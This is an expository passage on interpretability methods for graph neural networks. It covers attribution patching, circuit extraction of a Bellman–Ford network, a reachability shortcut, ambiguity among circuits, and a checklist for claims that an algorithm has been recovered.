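The corrupted version of a shortest-path problem has every edge weight set to zero and the starting values swapped, so the source starts at 1000 and every other node at 0. On the triangle with weights of 2 on s–a, 1 on a–b and 5 on s–b, a Bellman–Ford network would output 0 at every node after this corruption. If we run the network on the clean triangle and patch in the corrupted weights only at the connection that brings edge weights into the adding neuron in round two, the candidates at b become 0 through s, 2 through a, and b's old value of 5. The output at b drops from 3 to 0, so the connection matters.

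The corrupted graph has the same nodes and edges as the clean one but different features, so every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. Language model researchers do something similar when they change "The keys on the cabinet" to "The key on the cabinet", which changes the verb that should follow but keeps the words aligned. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that the gradient-based methods described next also need this alignment.

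Activation patching is slow because it requires a separate run for every connection. For one pair of graphs, the network above would need 18,240 runs.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the loss changes in a straight line as the value on a connection moves from clean to corrupted:

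score(i → j) = w(i,j) × ( z′(i) − z(i) ) × (slope of L with respect to the input of j)

The clean and corrupted outputs of neuron i are z(i) and z′(i), and w(i,j) is the weight of the connection between neurons i and j. He and colleagues leave w(i,j) out of the formula, as is usual for language models, where a component adds up the outputs it receives. The score for a connection between single neurons needs the weight, because a connection with a weight of zero transmits nothing, so patching it would have no effect.

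The straight-line assumption can fail badly when a network takes a minimum. In the triangle, the slope at b in round two is 1 for the route through a, which supplies the minimum, and 0 for the other candidates. Setting the weight of a–b to zero lowers it by 1, so attribution patching predicts that the output falls from 3 to 2. The real output was 0 because the direct road also became free, which the gradient did not capture.

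Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching effects in a small language model and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. In two of three tasks, however, ranking connections by these estimates recovered known circuits at least as well as a slower method based on real patching.

A slope of exactly zero causes a more serious problem. Suppose the weight of a–b is 6, so that the route through a has length 8 and the output at b is 5, the length of the direct edge. If corruption lowers the value of the route through a from 8 to 2, the output falls from 5 to 2. But at the clean value of 8, a small change in this route's value does not affect the output, so the slope and the score are both 0.

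Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this by averaging the slope over a series of inputs between the corrupted one and the clean one:

score(i → j) = w(i,j) × ( z′(i) − z(i) ) × average over k = 1, …, m of (slope of L at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

Here x is the clean input, x′ is the corrupted one and m is the number of steps. The averaging comes from integrated gradients. In the example, the slope is 1 while the route through a is shorter than 5 and 0 once it is longer. The slope averages 0.5 between 2 and 8, and 0.5 × (2 − 8) = −3, which is the true change. This is exact because only one value changes. In a real network all the features change together at each step, so the score is still an estimate.

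On six language tasks, circuits chosen with these averaged scores reproduced the behaviour of GPT-2 small at least as well as circuits chosen with the simpler scores. Circuits based on real patching sometimes did better than either. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough, but He and colleagues use 20, so their scores take about 20 times as much computation as the simple version.

### From scores to a connected circuit

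A neuron has a separate activation at every node of the input graph, so a connection gets one score per node. MINAR averages the scores over the nodes of a graph, averages the results over all the graphs in a set, and takes the absolute value at the end:

final score(i → j) = | average over graphs of ( average over nodes v of score(i → j) at v ) |

Averaging the scores across graphs before taking absolute values can hide important connections. If a connection scores +2 on half the graphs and −2 on the other half, its final score is 0, even though it matters on every graph. Taking absolute values first would avoid this.

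The highest-scoring connections don't necessarily form a working network. One of them may start at a neuron that receives no input from the rest of the selection, or end at one that leads nowhere. MINAR builds the circuit from complete paths instead:

1. Take the highest-scoring connection that is not yet in the circuit.
2. Among all the paths from an input of the network to an output that pass through this connection, find the one with the highest total score.
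3. Add the whole path to the circuit.
4. Repeat until K paths have been added.

Signals in a neural network only move forward, so the network has no loops, and finding the path with the highest total takes time proportional to the network's size. The same search is hard in a general graph. The path always runs from input to output, and researchers can use it as a standalone network.

He and colleagues also tried two simpler scores, the size of the weight and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight.

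### When training must produce Bellman–Ford

For this test case, MINAR's answer can be checked against a theorem, because Nerem and colleagues worked out what the smallest Bellman–Ford network looks like. Their loss is the average absolute error in the distances plus a charge for every parameter that isn't zero:

loss = average error + η × (number of nonzero parameters)

Suppose the network has L layers, its Message and Update networks have m layers each, and it has to learn K rounds of Bellman–Ford, where K is at most L. Let M be the number of reachable nodes in the training set, which must include a particular collection of small graphs. The theorem applies if the network's loss is within ε of the lowest possible value and

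ε < η < 1 / ( 2M (mL + mK + K) )

Then on every graph whose edge weights add up to less than the starting value of unreached nodes, the output at each node satisfies

(1 − Mε) × d ≤ output ≤ (1 + Mε) × d

where d is the length of the shortest route with at most K edges. (The last line of the proof has 2Mε in place of Mε.) The number of nodes in the graph doesn't appear anywhere in the bound.

The proof begins by counting parameters. A network can run K rounds with mL + mK + K nonzero parameters. In the network that He and colleagues studied, m, L and K are all 2, so the count is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. Fitting the training graphs requires all ten. The network can fit a single edge of weight 1 only if every layer of both Update networks has a nonzero weight, which accounts for four. It can fit another graph only if both Message networks use the neighbour's distance as well as the edge weight, which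 accounts for the other six.

A network with fewer than ten nonzero parameters makes errors that cost more than it saves. One with more than ten pays at least η extra, which is more than ε. Any network close enough to the minimum therefore has exactly ten, and each round reduces to a formula with two adjustable numbers, μ and ν:

new h(v) = μ × min over neighbours u of [ h(u) + ν × w(u,v) ]

When the errors on the training graphs are small, μ and ν can vary very little, except that the network may store distances on a different scale between rounds. For the ten-parameter network, the condition on ε also keeps Mε below 1/20, so the theorem guarantees distances within 5% of the true values on graphs of any size, or within 10% with the factor in the proof.

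The theorem starts from a low loss and does not promise that training will reach one. Gradient descent can't even work on this loss directly, because a count of nonzero parameters has no useful slope. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced the count with an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all parameters. They then ran the trained two-round network once, or three times in a row to get six rounds, and measured the relative error on new graphs:

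| Nodes in graph | No penalty, one pass | No penalty, three passes | L1 penalty, one pass | L1 penalty, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0202 | 0.0617 | 0.0036 | 0.0022 |
| 500 | 0.0242 | 0.0881 | 0.0036 | 0.0029 |
| 1,000 | 0.0183 | 0.0951 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 |

Both networks handle larger graphs, but the unpenalised network's error becomes three to five times as large with repeated use. This buildup suggests that the network has learned an approximation of the step.

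The theorem also doesn't show that every network that computes roughly the right distances follows the right procedure. In the 2026 version, Nerem and colleagues write that a network at the minimum implements Bellman–Ford, while one near the minimum computes the distances up to a proportional error.

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, proved a similar result for a weighted L1 penalty, which gradient descent can minimise directly. Their training set has only K + 1 graphs, all paths, and a loss within ε of the minimum keeps the error below ε(d + 1). But the network must have exactly K layers, and both the penalty and the edge weights in the training set grow exponentially with K. They too acknowledge that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find such a solution, so anyone with a trained network still has to look inside it.

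### The ten-connection circuit

He and colleagues trained a network using the setup of Nerem and colleagues, including the L1 penalty, and then ran MINAR on it. MINAR selected ten of the 18,240 connections, arranged as the theorem predicts. In each round, two connections bring a neighbour's distance and the edge weight into one neuron, which adds them. A third carries the sum to the point where the network takes the minimum, and two more carry the minimum through Update.

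They tested the circuit on 300 graphs, first by itself and then by deleting it from the full network:

| | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0578 |
| Circuit alone | 0.0545 |
| Full network without the circuit | 21,871 |

The ten connections are sufficient, and on their own they are slightly more accurate than the whole network. They are also necessary, but the size of the last number is not very informative, because the loss for a node is |1 − true distance / output|, which becomes enormous when the output is close to zero. If the true distance is 3 and the output is 0.001, that node alone contributes 2,999. As the formula is written, the loss also adds up the errors of all nodes within two steps of the source before averaging over graphs, so 0.0578 is the average total per graph, and the error at a single node is smaller.

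To read the procedure from the circuit, we also need its weights. In the sparse solution that Nerem and colleagues describe, the first round multiplies the neighbour's distance and the edge weight by the same positive number. The second round divides the stored distance by that number and uses the edge weight unchanged. With these weights, we can work out what the circuit will do on an untested graph.

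This was an easy case for circuit extraction. The L1 penalty had already pushed most weights toward zero, and ranking connections by the size of their weights found the same ten. Only the gradient with respect to the weights did worse, needing 12 connections. The result confirms that MINAR finds the right circuit when the correct circuit is known from theory, but it doesn't show that patching scores were needed to find it.

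He and colleagues repeated the experiment from four other random starting points. Each time they found a circuit that worked in the same way but used different neurons, so more than one circuit can carry out the same task.

### A minimum built from other operations

In an earlier experiment, He and colleagues trained the same kind of network on graphs in which a node did not count as its own neighbour. The minimum then covered only the offers from other nodes, so Update had to compare the smallest offer with the node's old value. Update has no minimum operation and can only form weighted sums and apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

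MINAR found a circuit of 17 connections, with a test loss of 0.0599 compared with 0.0642 for the full network. Reading the weights by hand, He and colleagues found that part of the circuit computes the minimum using an identity:

min(best offer, old value) = best offer − ReLU(best offer − old value)

In round one on the triangle, b has an old value of 1000 and a best offer of 5. The ReLU gives 0, so b's new value is 5. The source has an old value of 0 and a best offer of 1002, through a. The ReLU gives 1002, and subtracting that from the offer keeps the source at 0.

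The trained weights only approximate this formula. The neuron that makes the comparison computes 0.5905 × (best offer) − 0.6102 × (old value), so the best offer has to be about 3.3% larger than the old value before the correction begins. If a node's old distance is 100 and its best offer is 102, the printed weights imply that the circuit would keep 102 instead of correcting it to 100. On a test set, this would appear only as a small average error.

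No subgraph of an input could have revealed the ReLU identity. Finding it also does more than confirm a guess, because Bellman–Ford specifies that a node must keep the smaller value, but not how a network should compute that value without a minimum operation at that point.

### Pruning after the network already works

The network with ten connections performed well on large test graphs after about 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. If He and colleagues had used only the ten final connections at that stage, the result would have been poor. Those connections did not work by themselves until about epoch 3,000. Running MINAR on saved copies of the network showed what happened in between:

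| Epoch | Connections in the circuit | Test loss of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73 | 0.0578 |
| 2,000 | 31 | 0.0565 |
| 3,000 and later | 10 | 0.0545 (at the end of training) |

The L1 penalty can account for this. Suppose a signal has to pass through two connections in a row and come out unchanged. One path with two weights of 1 has a total penalty of 2. Two parallel paths that each carry half the signal need four weights of about 0.71, for a total penalty of 2.83. Both arrangements produce the same output and so the same prediction error, but the penalty still pushes training toward the single path long after the error has stopped falling.

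In other networks, researchers have found leftover circuits that memorise training examples or follow crude rules, and that regularisation later removes. He et al. report that their network, by contrast, needed its extra connections while they were present. In the version where nodes were not their own neighbours, the last of these connections helped to compute the minimum and disappeared only around epoch 18,000.

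Good test performance is a poor signal for when to extract a circuit. At epoch 1,000, MINAR would have returned 73 connections that work as well as the final ten but are much harder to read. A circuit may be large because training stopped early rather than because the algorithm is complicated.

### A shortcut for reachability

He and colleagues then trained a network on two tasks together, predicting the distance and predicting whether each node can be reached from the source within two steps. Breadth-first search solves the second task without using edge weights. It marks the source, then marks every neighbour of a marked node, and repeats. For this task, the network received an extra input, set to 1 at the source and 0 everywhere else.

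It classified every node in the test set correctly. MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections out of 18,432, almost identical to the Bellman–Ford circuit. The reachability answer came from a single internal value z, which represents the shortest-path distance:

reachability score = −0.2927 × z + 2.6463

The network outputs "reachable" when the score is positive, which happens when z is below 2.6463 / 0.2927, or about 9.04, and "unreachable" when z is above that value. Unreached nodes keep a distance near the starting value of 1000, so the network checks whether the distance is small instead of running a separate search.

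The circuit alone classified 98.31% of nodes correctly. Without it, the network's accuracy fell to 81.98%, the same as labeling every node reachable.

The formula implies that the network should fail on some very simple graphs, although He and colleagues don't report testing this. In a graph with only a source, one other node and an edge between them, the other node is reachable in one step, whatever the edge's weight. But if z equals the distance, a weight of 10 gives a score of −0.28, so the network should answer "unreachable".

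He and colleagues don't state the scale of z, and the network may store distances multiplied by some constant, but the argument still works. Because the network classified the unreachable test nodes correctly, a distance of 1000 must put z above the threshold. A node at a distance of 999 has almost the same z, so the network should almost certainly classify it as unreachable too. Anyone with the trained network could find the exact threshold by raising the weight of the single edge from 1 to 999 and noting where the answer changes. A network that ran breadth-first search would give the same answer throughout. The test should use the full network because the circuit is slightly less accurate, which means connections outside it affect some answers.

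The perfect test score implies that no reachable node in the test set was far enough away to cross the threshold. The test graphs were much larger than the training graphs, but larger graphs don't necessarily have longer two-step distances. The threshold may come from the training data. The longest of the specially chosen training paths has a length of 4 + 5 = 9, and if z is the plain distance, the threshold is just above that. This is only a guess, since the training set also contained paths with random weights.

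An explanation subgraph would not have exposed the shortcut either. Suppose the graph is a line from s through a to b, with edge weights of 2 and 1. Breadth-first search finds that b is reachable, and deleting either edge makes it unreachable. The network with the shortcut computes a distance of 3 to b, so it also outputs "reachable". Deleting either edge leaves b's distance at 1000, and the output changes to "unreachable". A deletion-based explainer would mark both edges in both cases, and the explanation would pass the same tests of sufficiency and necessity.

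The two procedures respond differently to a deletion only if it leaves a route long enough to cross the threshold, and the test graphs apparently contained few or no such routes. Gradients would provide a clue, because the score falls as edge weights rise, while reachability should not depend on edge weights. But the edges with nonzero gradients would be those on the shortest path from s to b, which are the edges a user would expect to see marked.

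### Seven tasks in one network

The networks so far were small, sparse and almost perfectly trained. He and colleagues also tried MINAR on a less tidy network, trained on seven tasks from a standard benchmark of textbook algorithms. Each task has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share a GNN with 99,712 connections, which runs repeatedly and does most of the computation. Two of the tasks are to find articulation points, which are nodes whose removal would disconnect the graph, and bridges, which are edges with the same property. Another is Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that joins all the nodes.

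Training used graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. Accuracy was uneven:

| Task | Accuracy on 16 nodes | Accuracy on 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.90% | 98.25% |
| Articulation points | 94.63% | 97.42% |
| Bridges | 78.68% | 88.22% |
| Bellman–Ford | 93.75% | 82.55% |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 93.37% | 81.50% |
| Prim's algorithm | 81.15% | 48.18% |
| Depth-first search | 70.73% | 36.42% |

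A circuit for depth-first search in this network is the part that produces the network's answers, right or wrong. It can't carry out depth-first search, because the network gets most of the answers wrong on large graphs.

He and colleagues therefore compared each circuit with the full network instead of the correct answers. They used two scores with the same names as the fidelity scores for subgraphs. Fid+ is the share of predictions that change when the circuit is removed, and Fid− is the share that change when only the circuit is kept. A good circuit has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−. The characterization score combines them as a harmonic mean:

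characterization = 2 × Fid+ × (1 − Fid−) / ( Fid+ + (1 − Fid−) )

If removing a circuit changes 80% of the predictions and keeping only the circuit changes 10%, the score is 0.85. The printed definitions of Fid+ and Fid− have an inequality sign where there should be an equals sign. As printed, they measure the share of predictions that stay the same, which would give this circuit a score of only 0.13. The corrected definitions are consistent with the paper's description of which values are better.

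For most tasks, both kinds of attribution patching found better circuits than ranking connections by weight, so the size of a weight was no longer a reliable guide in this denser network. But the plain gradient with respect to each weight, which had done worst on the Bellman–Ford network, often beat both patching methods. The best scoring method evidently depends on the network.

With K set to 500 paths, every circuit contained less than 1% of the connections. He and colleagues measured how much the circuits for different tasks overlapped, counting connections with large weights more heavily. The circuits for Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and Bellman–Ford shared many connections. So did the circuits for depth-first search, articulation points and bridges. The usual methods for finding articulation points and bridges are based on depth-first search. This sharing could help explain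 why training on related tasks together sometimes improves accuracy on each.

The overlap could also have a less interesting explanation. Of the seven tasks, only Dijkstra's algorithm, Prim's algorithm and Bellman–Ford have edge weights in their input, so their circuits could overlap because they all have to bring in those weights, even if they use them differently afterwards.

Another doubt concerns the corrupted graphs, which He and colleagues made for this network by setting all input features to zero and keeping the structure. Articulation points and bridges depend only on the structure. The only feature that changes in these tasks is each node's position number in a list, which is irrelevant to the right answer. The scores for these tasks therefore measure how the network responds to losing the position numbers, and may miss connections that process the structure. He and colleagues suggest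 that changing the structure could be worth trying here, but then the clean and corrupted activations would no longer match up one to one.

They also did not translate any of the seven circuits into a procedure. One percent of this network is nearly 1,000 connections, about a hundred times as many as in the Bellman–Ford circuit. No known theorem specifies what those connections should look like.

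## Checking a claim that the algorithm has been recovered

A claim that a circuit carries out a particular algorithm needs the same scrutiny as a subgraph explanation, partly because researchers find and test both in much the same way.

### Circuit discovery as attribution

MINAR uses gradients to score a neural network's connections, as saliency and integrated gradients do to score parts of an input. He and colleagues compare attribution patching to multiplying an input by its gradient, a standard explanation method. They also test their circuits for sufficiency and necessity, and combine the two using the characterization score from GraphFramEx, a framework for evaluating GNN explainers. A sceptic could therefore object that MINAR is just another attribution method, applied to weights instead of edges.

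Some known weaknesses of the scores used for subgraphs apply to circuits too. A circuit that contains every connection in the network gets a nearly perfect characterization score, because keeping it changes no predictions and removing it changes most of them. The score means little without the circuit's size, as with padded subgraphs.

The objection is right about the method, but the two methods produce different things. An explanation subgraph consists of edges from one input, so the path from s through a to b doesn't help predict what the network will do on another graph. A circuit consists of weights that the network applies to every input, so researchers can run it alone on a new graph. If the circuit is small enough, they can also write it as a formula, as with the ten-connection Bellman–Ford circuit.

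This reply works only for circuits that someone has interpreted. Each circuit in the seven-task network still only identifies a location, as a marked subgraph does. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand, and count circuit discovery as only one part of that work.

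A procedure can also be recovered without a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes 1990s research on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. The researchers sorted each network's internal vectors into states and described the network as a finite-state automaton, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

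Even a small, readable circuit may not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

Several procedures can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. These procedures use different intermediate values but give the same answer for all four combinations of inputs.

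Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid readings as a set of logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000. One source of ambiguity is the choice of cutoff between "false" and "true". For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It is an "or" gate if the cutoff is between 0 and 1, and an "and" gate if the cutoff is between 1 and 2.

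They then worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate values of each. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' values and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network ran that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so two incompatible algorithms passed the same intervention test in the same network.

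The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond about four gates did not reduce it further. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

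XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs and a yes-or-no output, so very different computations can easily agree on all of them. A shortest-path circuit has to match numerical distances on hundreds of graphs, which fewer alternative circuits can do. In the solutions that Nerem and colleagues describe, the network has only ten nonzero parameters and needs all of them, so it contains no second circuit. A sparsity penalty during training can remove alternative circuits from the network, whereas picking the smallest circuit after training leaves them in place.

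### Two algorithms for adding on a clock

Small changes to a network's design can also lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59, which means that the count returns to 0 after 58. The networks learned to place the numbers around circles. On an ordinary clock face, where each hour covers 30°, the two algorithms they found would add 2 and 3 like this:

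- The Clock algorithm adds the angles, 60° + 90° = 150°, which is the position of 5.
- The Pizza algorithm finds the point halfway along the straight line between 2 and 3. This point lies in the direction of 75°, and doubling the angle gives 150°.

The Pizza algorithm has trouble with opposite numbers. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. The same is true of 2 and 8, even though their sum is different. The weakness is visible in the scores that the algorithms give to each possible answer c when adding a and b:

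Clock score = cos( w × (a + b − c) )

Pizza score = | cos( w × (a − b) / 2 ) | × cos( w × (a + b − c) )

Here w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza score approaches zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle.

A standard transformer learned the Clock algorithm, while one with constant attention learned the Pizza algorithm. Both networks contained circles, so finding circles doesn't show which of the two algorithms a network runs. Zhong and colleagues isolated individual circles in the constant-attention network and compared its outputs with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. If they had tested only the Clock formula, 75% might have seemed like good support for the wrong algorithm.

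The network's errors provided further evidence. With only one circle, the constant-attention network was always wrong for certain differences between a and b, as expected if it runs the Pizza algorithm. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The constant-attention network normally uses several circles, which compensates for this weakness because numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another.

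*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In this account, each neuron responds to a group of possible answers, and combining neurons with different groupings singles out the right one. The account correctly predicts that the number of different groupings a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

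The number of algorithms therefore depends on the level of description. The general account covers both networks, but only the Pizza description lets us predict trouble with opposite numbers. Similarly, a network running Bellman–Ford can take the minimum while aggregating messages or build the minimum from ReLUs. Both count as Bellman–Ford at a high level, but only the lower-level description shows that a slightly inaccurate ReLU version may keep a distance of 102 when it should keep 100.

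### Circuits with provable guarantees

A circuit can match the full network on every test input and still differ from it on inputs in between. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) addresses this with a verifier, a program that proves limits on what a neural network can output. The circuit and the full network receive the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other for every input in a continuous region.

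Their search starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time, making the removal permanent if the circuit still passes the check. They ran it on small vision networks, once with a check on sampled inputs and once with the verifier. The proof-based circuits agree with the network throughout the region by construction. The table shows how often the sample-based circuits did too:

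| Dataset | Sample-based circuits that agreed throughout | Average size, sample-based | Average size, proof-based | Time per proof-based circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most of the sample-based circuits failed, but adding one to three components on average was enough to get a guarantee. Getting the guarantee takes longer than the sample-based search, which took less than half a second.

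The values assigned to the removed components also matter. Researchers often use zero or each component's average. When Hadad and colleagues allowed a continuous range of values instead, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found using these two choices still agreed with the network. Neither choice was consistently better.

A circuit can contain unnecessary parts even if removing any one of them breaks it. Suppose a circuit uses XOR to combine three components whose values are y, x and x. The two x's cancel, so the output is y. Removing one x makes the output wrong, but removing both leaves it correct. A researcher who deletes connections one at a time could miss that both are unnecessary.

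These proofs are not yet practical for large networks. For a GNN, such a proof would most naturally cover one graph at a time, with edge weights that vary within a range. Nerem and colleagues' theorem covers graphs of every size, but only for networks that bring a particular loss close enough to its minimum.

### A checklist

These results suggest five checks on a claim to have recovered an algorithm. A claim can pass the early checks and fail a later one.

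1. **State the procedure and its range.** For the ten-connection circuit, the claim could be that it returns the length of the shortest route with at most two edges, on any graph whose edge weights add up to less than 1000. The depth-first search circuit in the seven-task network fails this check, because nobody has written down what it does.

2. **Predict the internal values.** The procedure should give the values at each node after each round, up to a simple change of scale. The claim that an accurate attention network runs textbook breadth-first search fails if a newly fitted probe can't recover the set of reached nodes from the network's vectors in later rounds.

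3. **Change those values and predict the output.** The network that held i + j in a neuron it never used passes the second check and fails this one. The changes should be large enough to separate rival procedures. In the triangle with weights of 2 on s–a, 1 on a–b and 5 on s–b, raising the stored distance at a from 2 to 2.5 gives 3.5 at b, whether the network takes the shortest route or always goes through a. Raising it to 10 gives 5 in the first case and 11 in the second. The XOR results show that two algorithms can both pass, so the researcher should also explain what the neurons left out of the account are doing, as Méloux and colleagues recommend.

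4. **Predict errors on new inputs.** Suppose someone claims that the reachability network runs breadth-first search and treats any small stored distance as a "reached" mark. On the test graphs, this claim could pass all the earlier checks. Replacing a small distance with 1000 would make the nodes beyond it unreachable, as breadth-first search predicts. But the claim predicts no errors on a graph with one very long edge, where the formula in the circuit implies that the network will answer "unreachable".

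5. **Repeat the analysis with other corruptions, scoring methods and seeds.** The sample-based vision circuits fail this check, since many stopped matching the network when the removed components took other values. The circuit for articulation points might fail it too, since the corrupted graphs used to find it kept the structure that determines the answer. A different result from another seed needs more care. It may mean that the second network learned a different algorithm, in which case the claim can still be true of the first network but not of the training method in general.

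### Why two studies of Bellman–Ford disagree

He and colleagues found a circuit that carries out Bellman–Ford almost exactly, while Saldyt and Kambhampati found networks that resembled it only in the early steps. The two studies used different kinds of network and trained them differently:

| | He and colleagues | Saldyt and Kambhampati |
|---|---|---|
| How a node combines messages | Minimum | Average with learned attention weights |
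| Where edge weights enter | In the messages | In the attention weights and the decoder, in the standard version |
| Penalty on the size of weights | L1 penalty | None by default |
| Rounds | Two | One for each step of the algorithm |
| Training graphs | A few small graphs, mostly chosen to force the right solution | A standard benchmark with graphs of 4 to 16 nodes |
| Output | Distance | Previous node on the path |

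In the first study, the network only has to learn an addition because its design already computes the minimum. In the second, the network has to approximate the minimum with an average, and the standard version has no natural place to add edge weights to distances during message passing. Small errors also have more rounds to build up.

Some experiments isolate the effect of a single difference. Nerem and colleagues trained the same minimum-aggregating network with and without the L1 penalty, and the final test error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. Saldyt and Kambhampati gave edge weights a direct route into the node vectors, which raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 74.4% in networks with about 500 learned weights.

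For the seven-task network, He and colleagues used the same tool that was used to find the ten-connection circuit. This network aggregated with a maximum, which can do the same job as a minimum, but it was denser and was trained on benchmark data. Its Bellman–Ford answers were far from perfect on larger graphs, and the circuit was too large to read easily. This suggests that the disagreement comes mainly from differences between the networks, not from the methods used to study them. The comparison is imperfect because this network also had to learn six other tasks. Training an attention network on the small chosen graphs with an L1 penalty would help show how much the built-in minimum matters.

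The exact result therefore shows that a GNN can learn Bellman–Ford when its design and training strongly favour that algorithm, but it is not evidence that an ordinary GNN trained on shortest paths will learn it.

### Networks with no candidate algorithm

A network that predicts toxicity or classifies people in a social network usually has none of these advantages. No textbook algorithm exists for the task, so researchers have no trace to look for and no theorem describing the right circuit. They can still extract a circuit and test whether it reproduces the network's predictions, but they would then have to work out the procedure from the weights alone. He and colleagues studied only networks trained on textbook algorithms.

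Choosing the corrupted inputs is harder too. For shortest paths, setting the edge weights to zero removes the information the algorithm needs. In a molecule, changing an oxygen atom to carbon alters the element, the chemical group and possibly the charge, so a connection with a high score could be responding to any of these. He and colleagues note that a corruption has to target the behaviour of interest, which is difficult when that behaviour is part of a more complex task.

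A more realistic goal is to recover one step of the procedure over a narrow range of inputs. Subgraph explanations can suggest what to test. If they repeatedly mark NO2 groups, a researcher could propose that, in molecules with up to three NO2 groups, each one adds a fixed amount to the network's "mutagenic" score before the score is converted to a probability. The second group should then raise the score as much as the first. If it adds almost nothing, the network may be detecting only whether a group is present. The researcher could then look for the internal value that records the count or presence of the group, change it, and see whether the score changes by the predicted amount.
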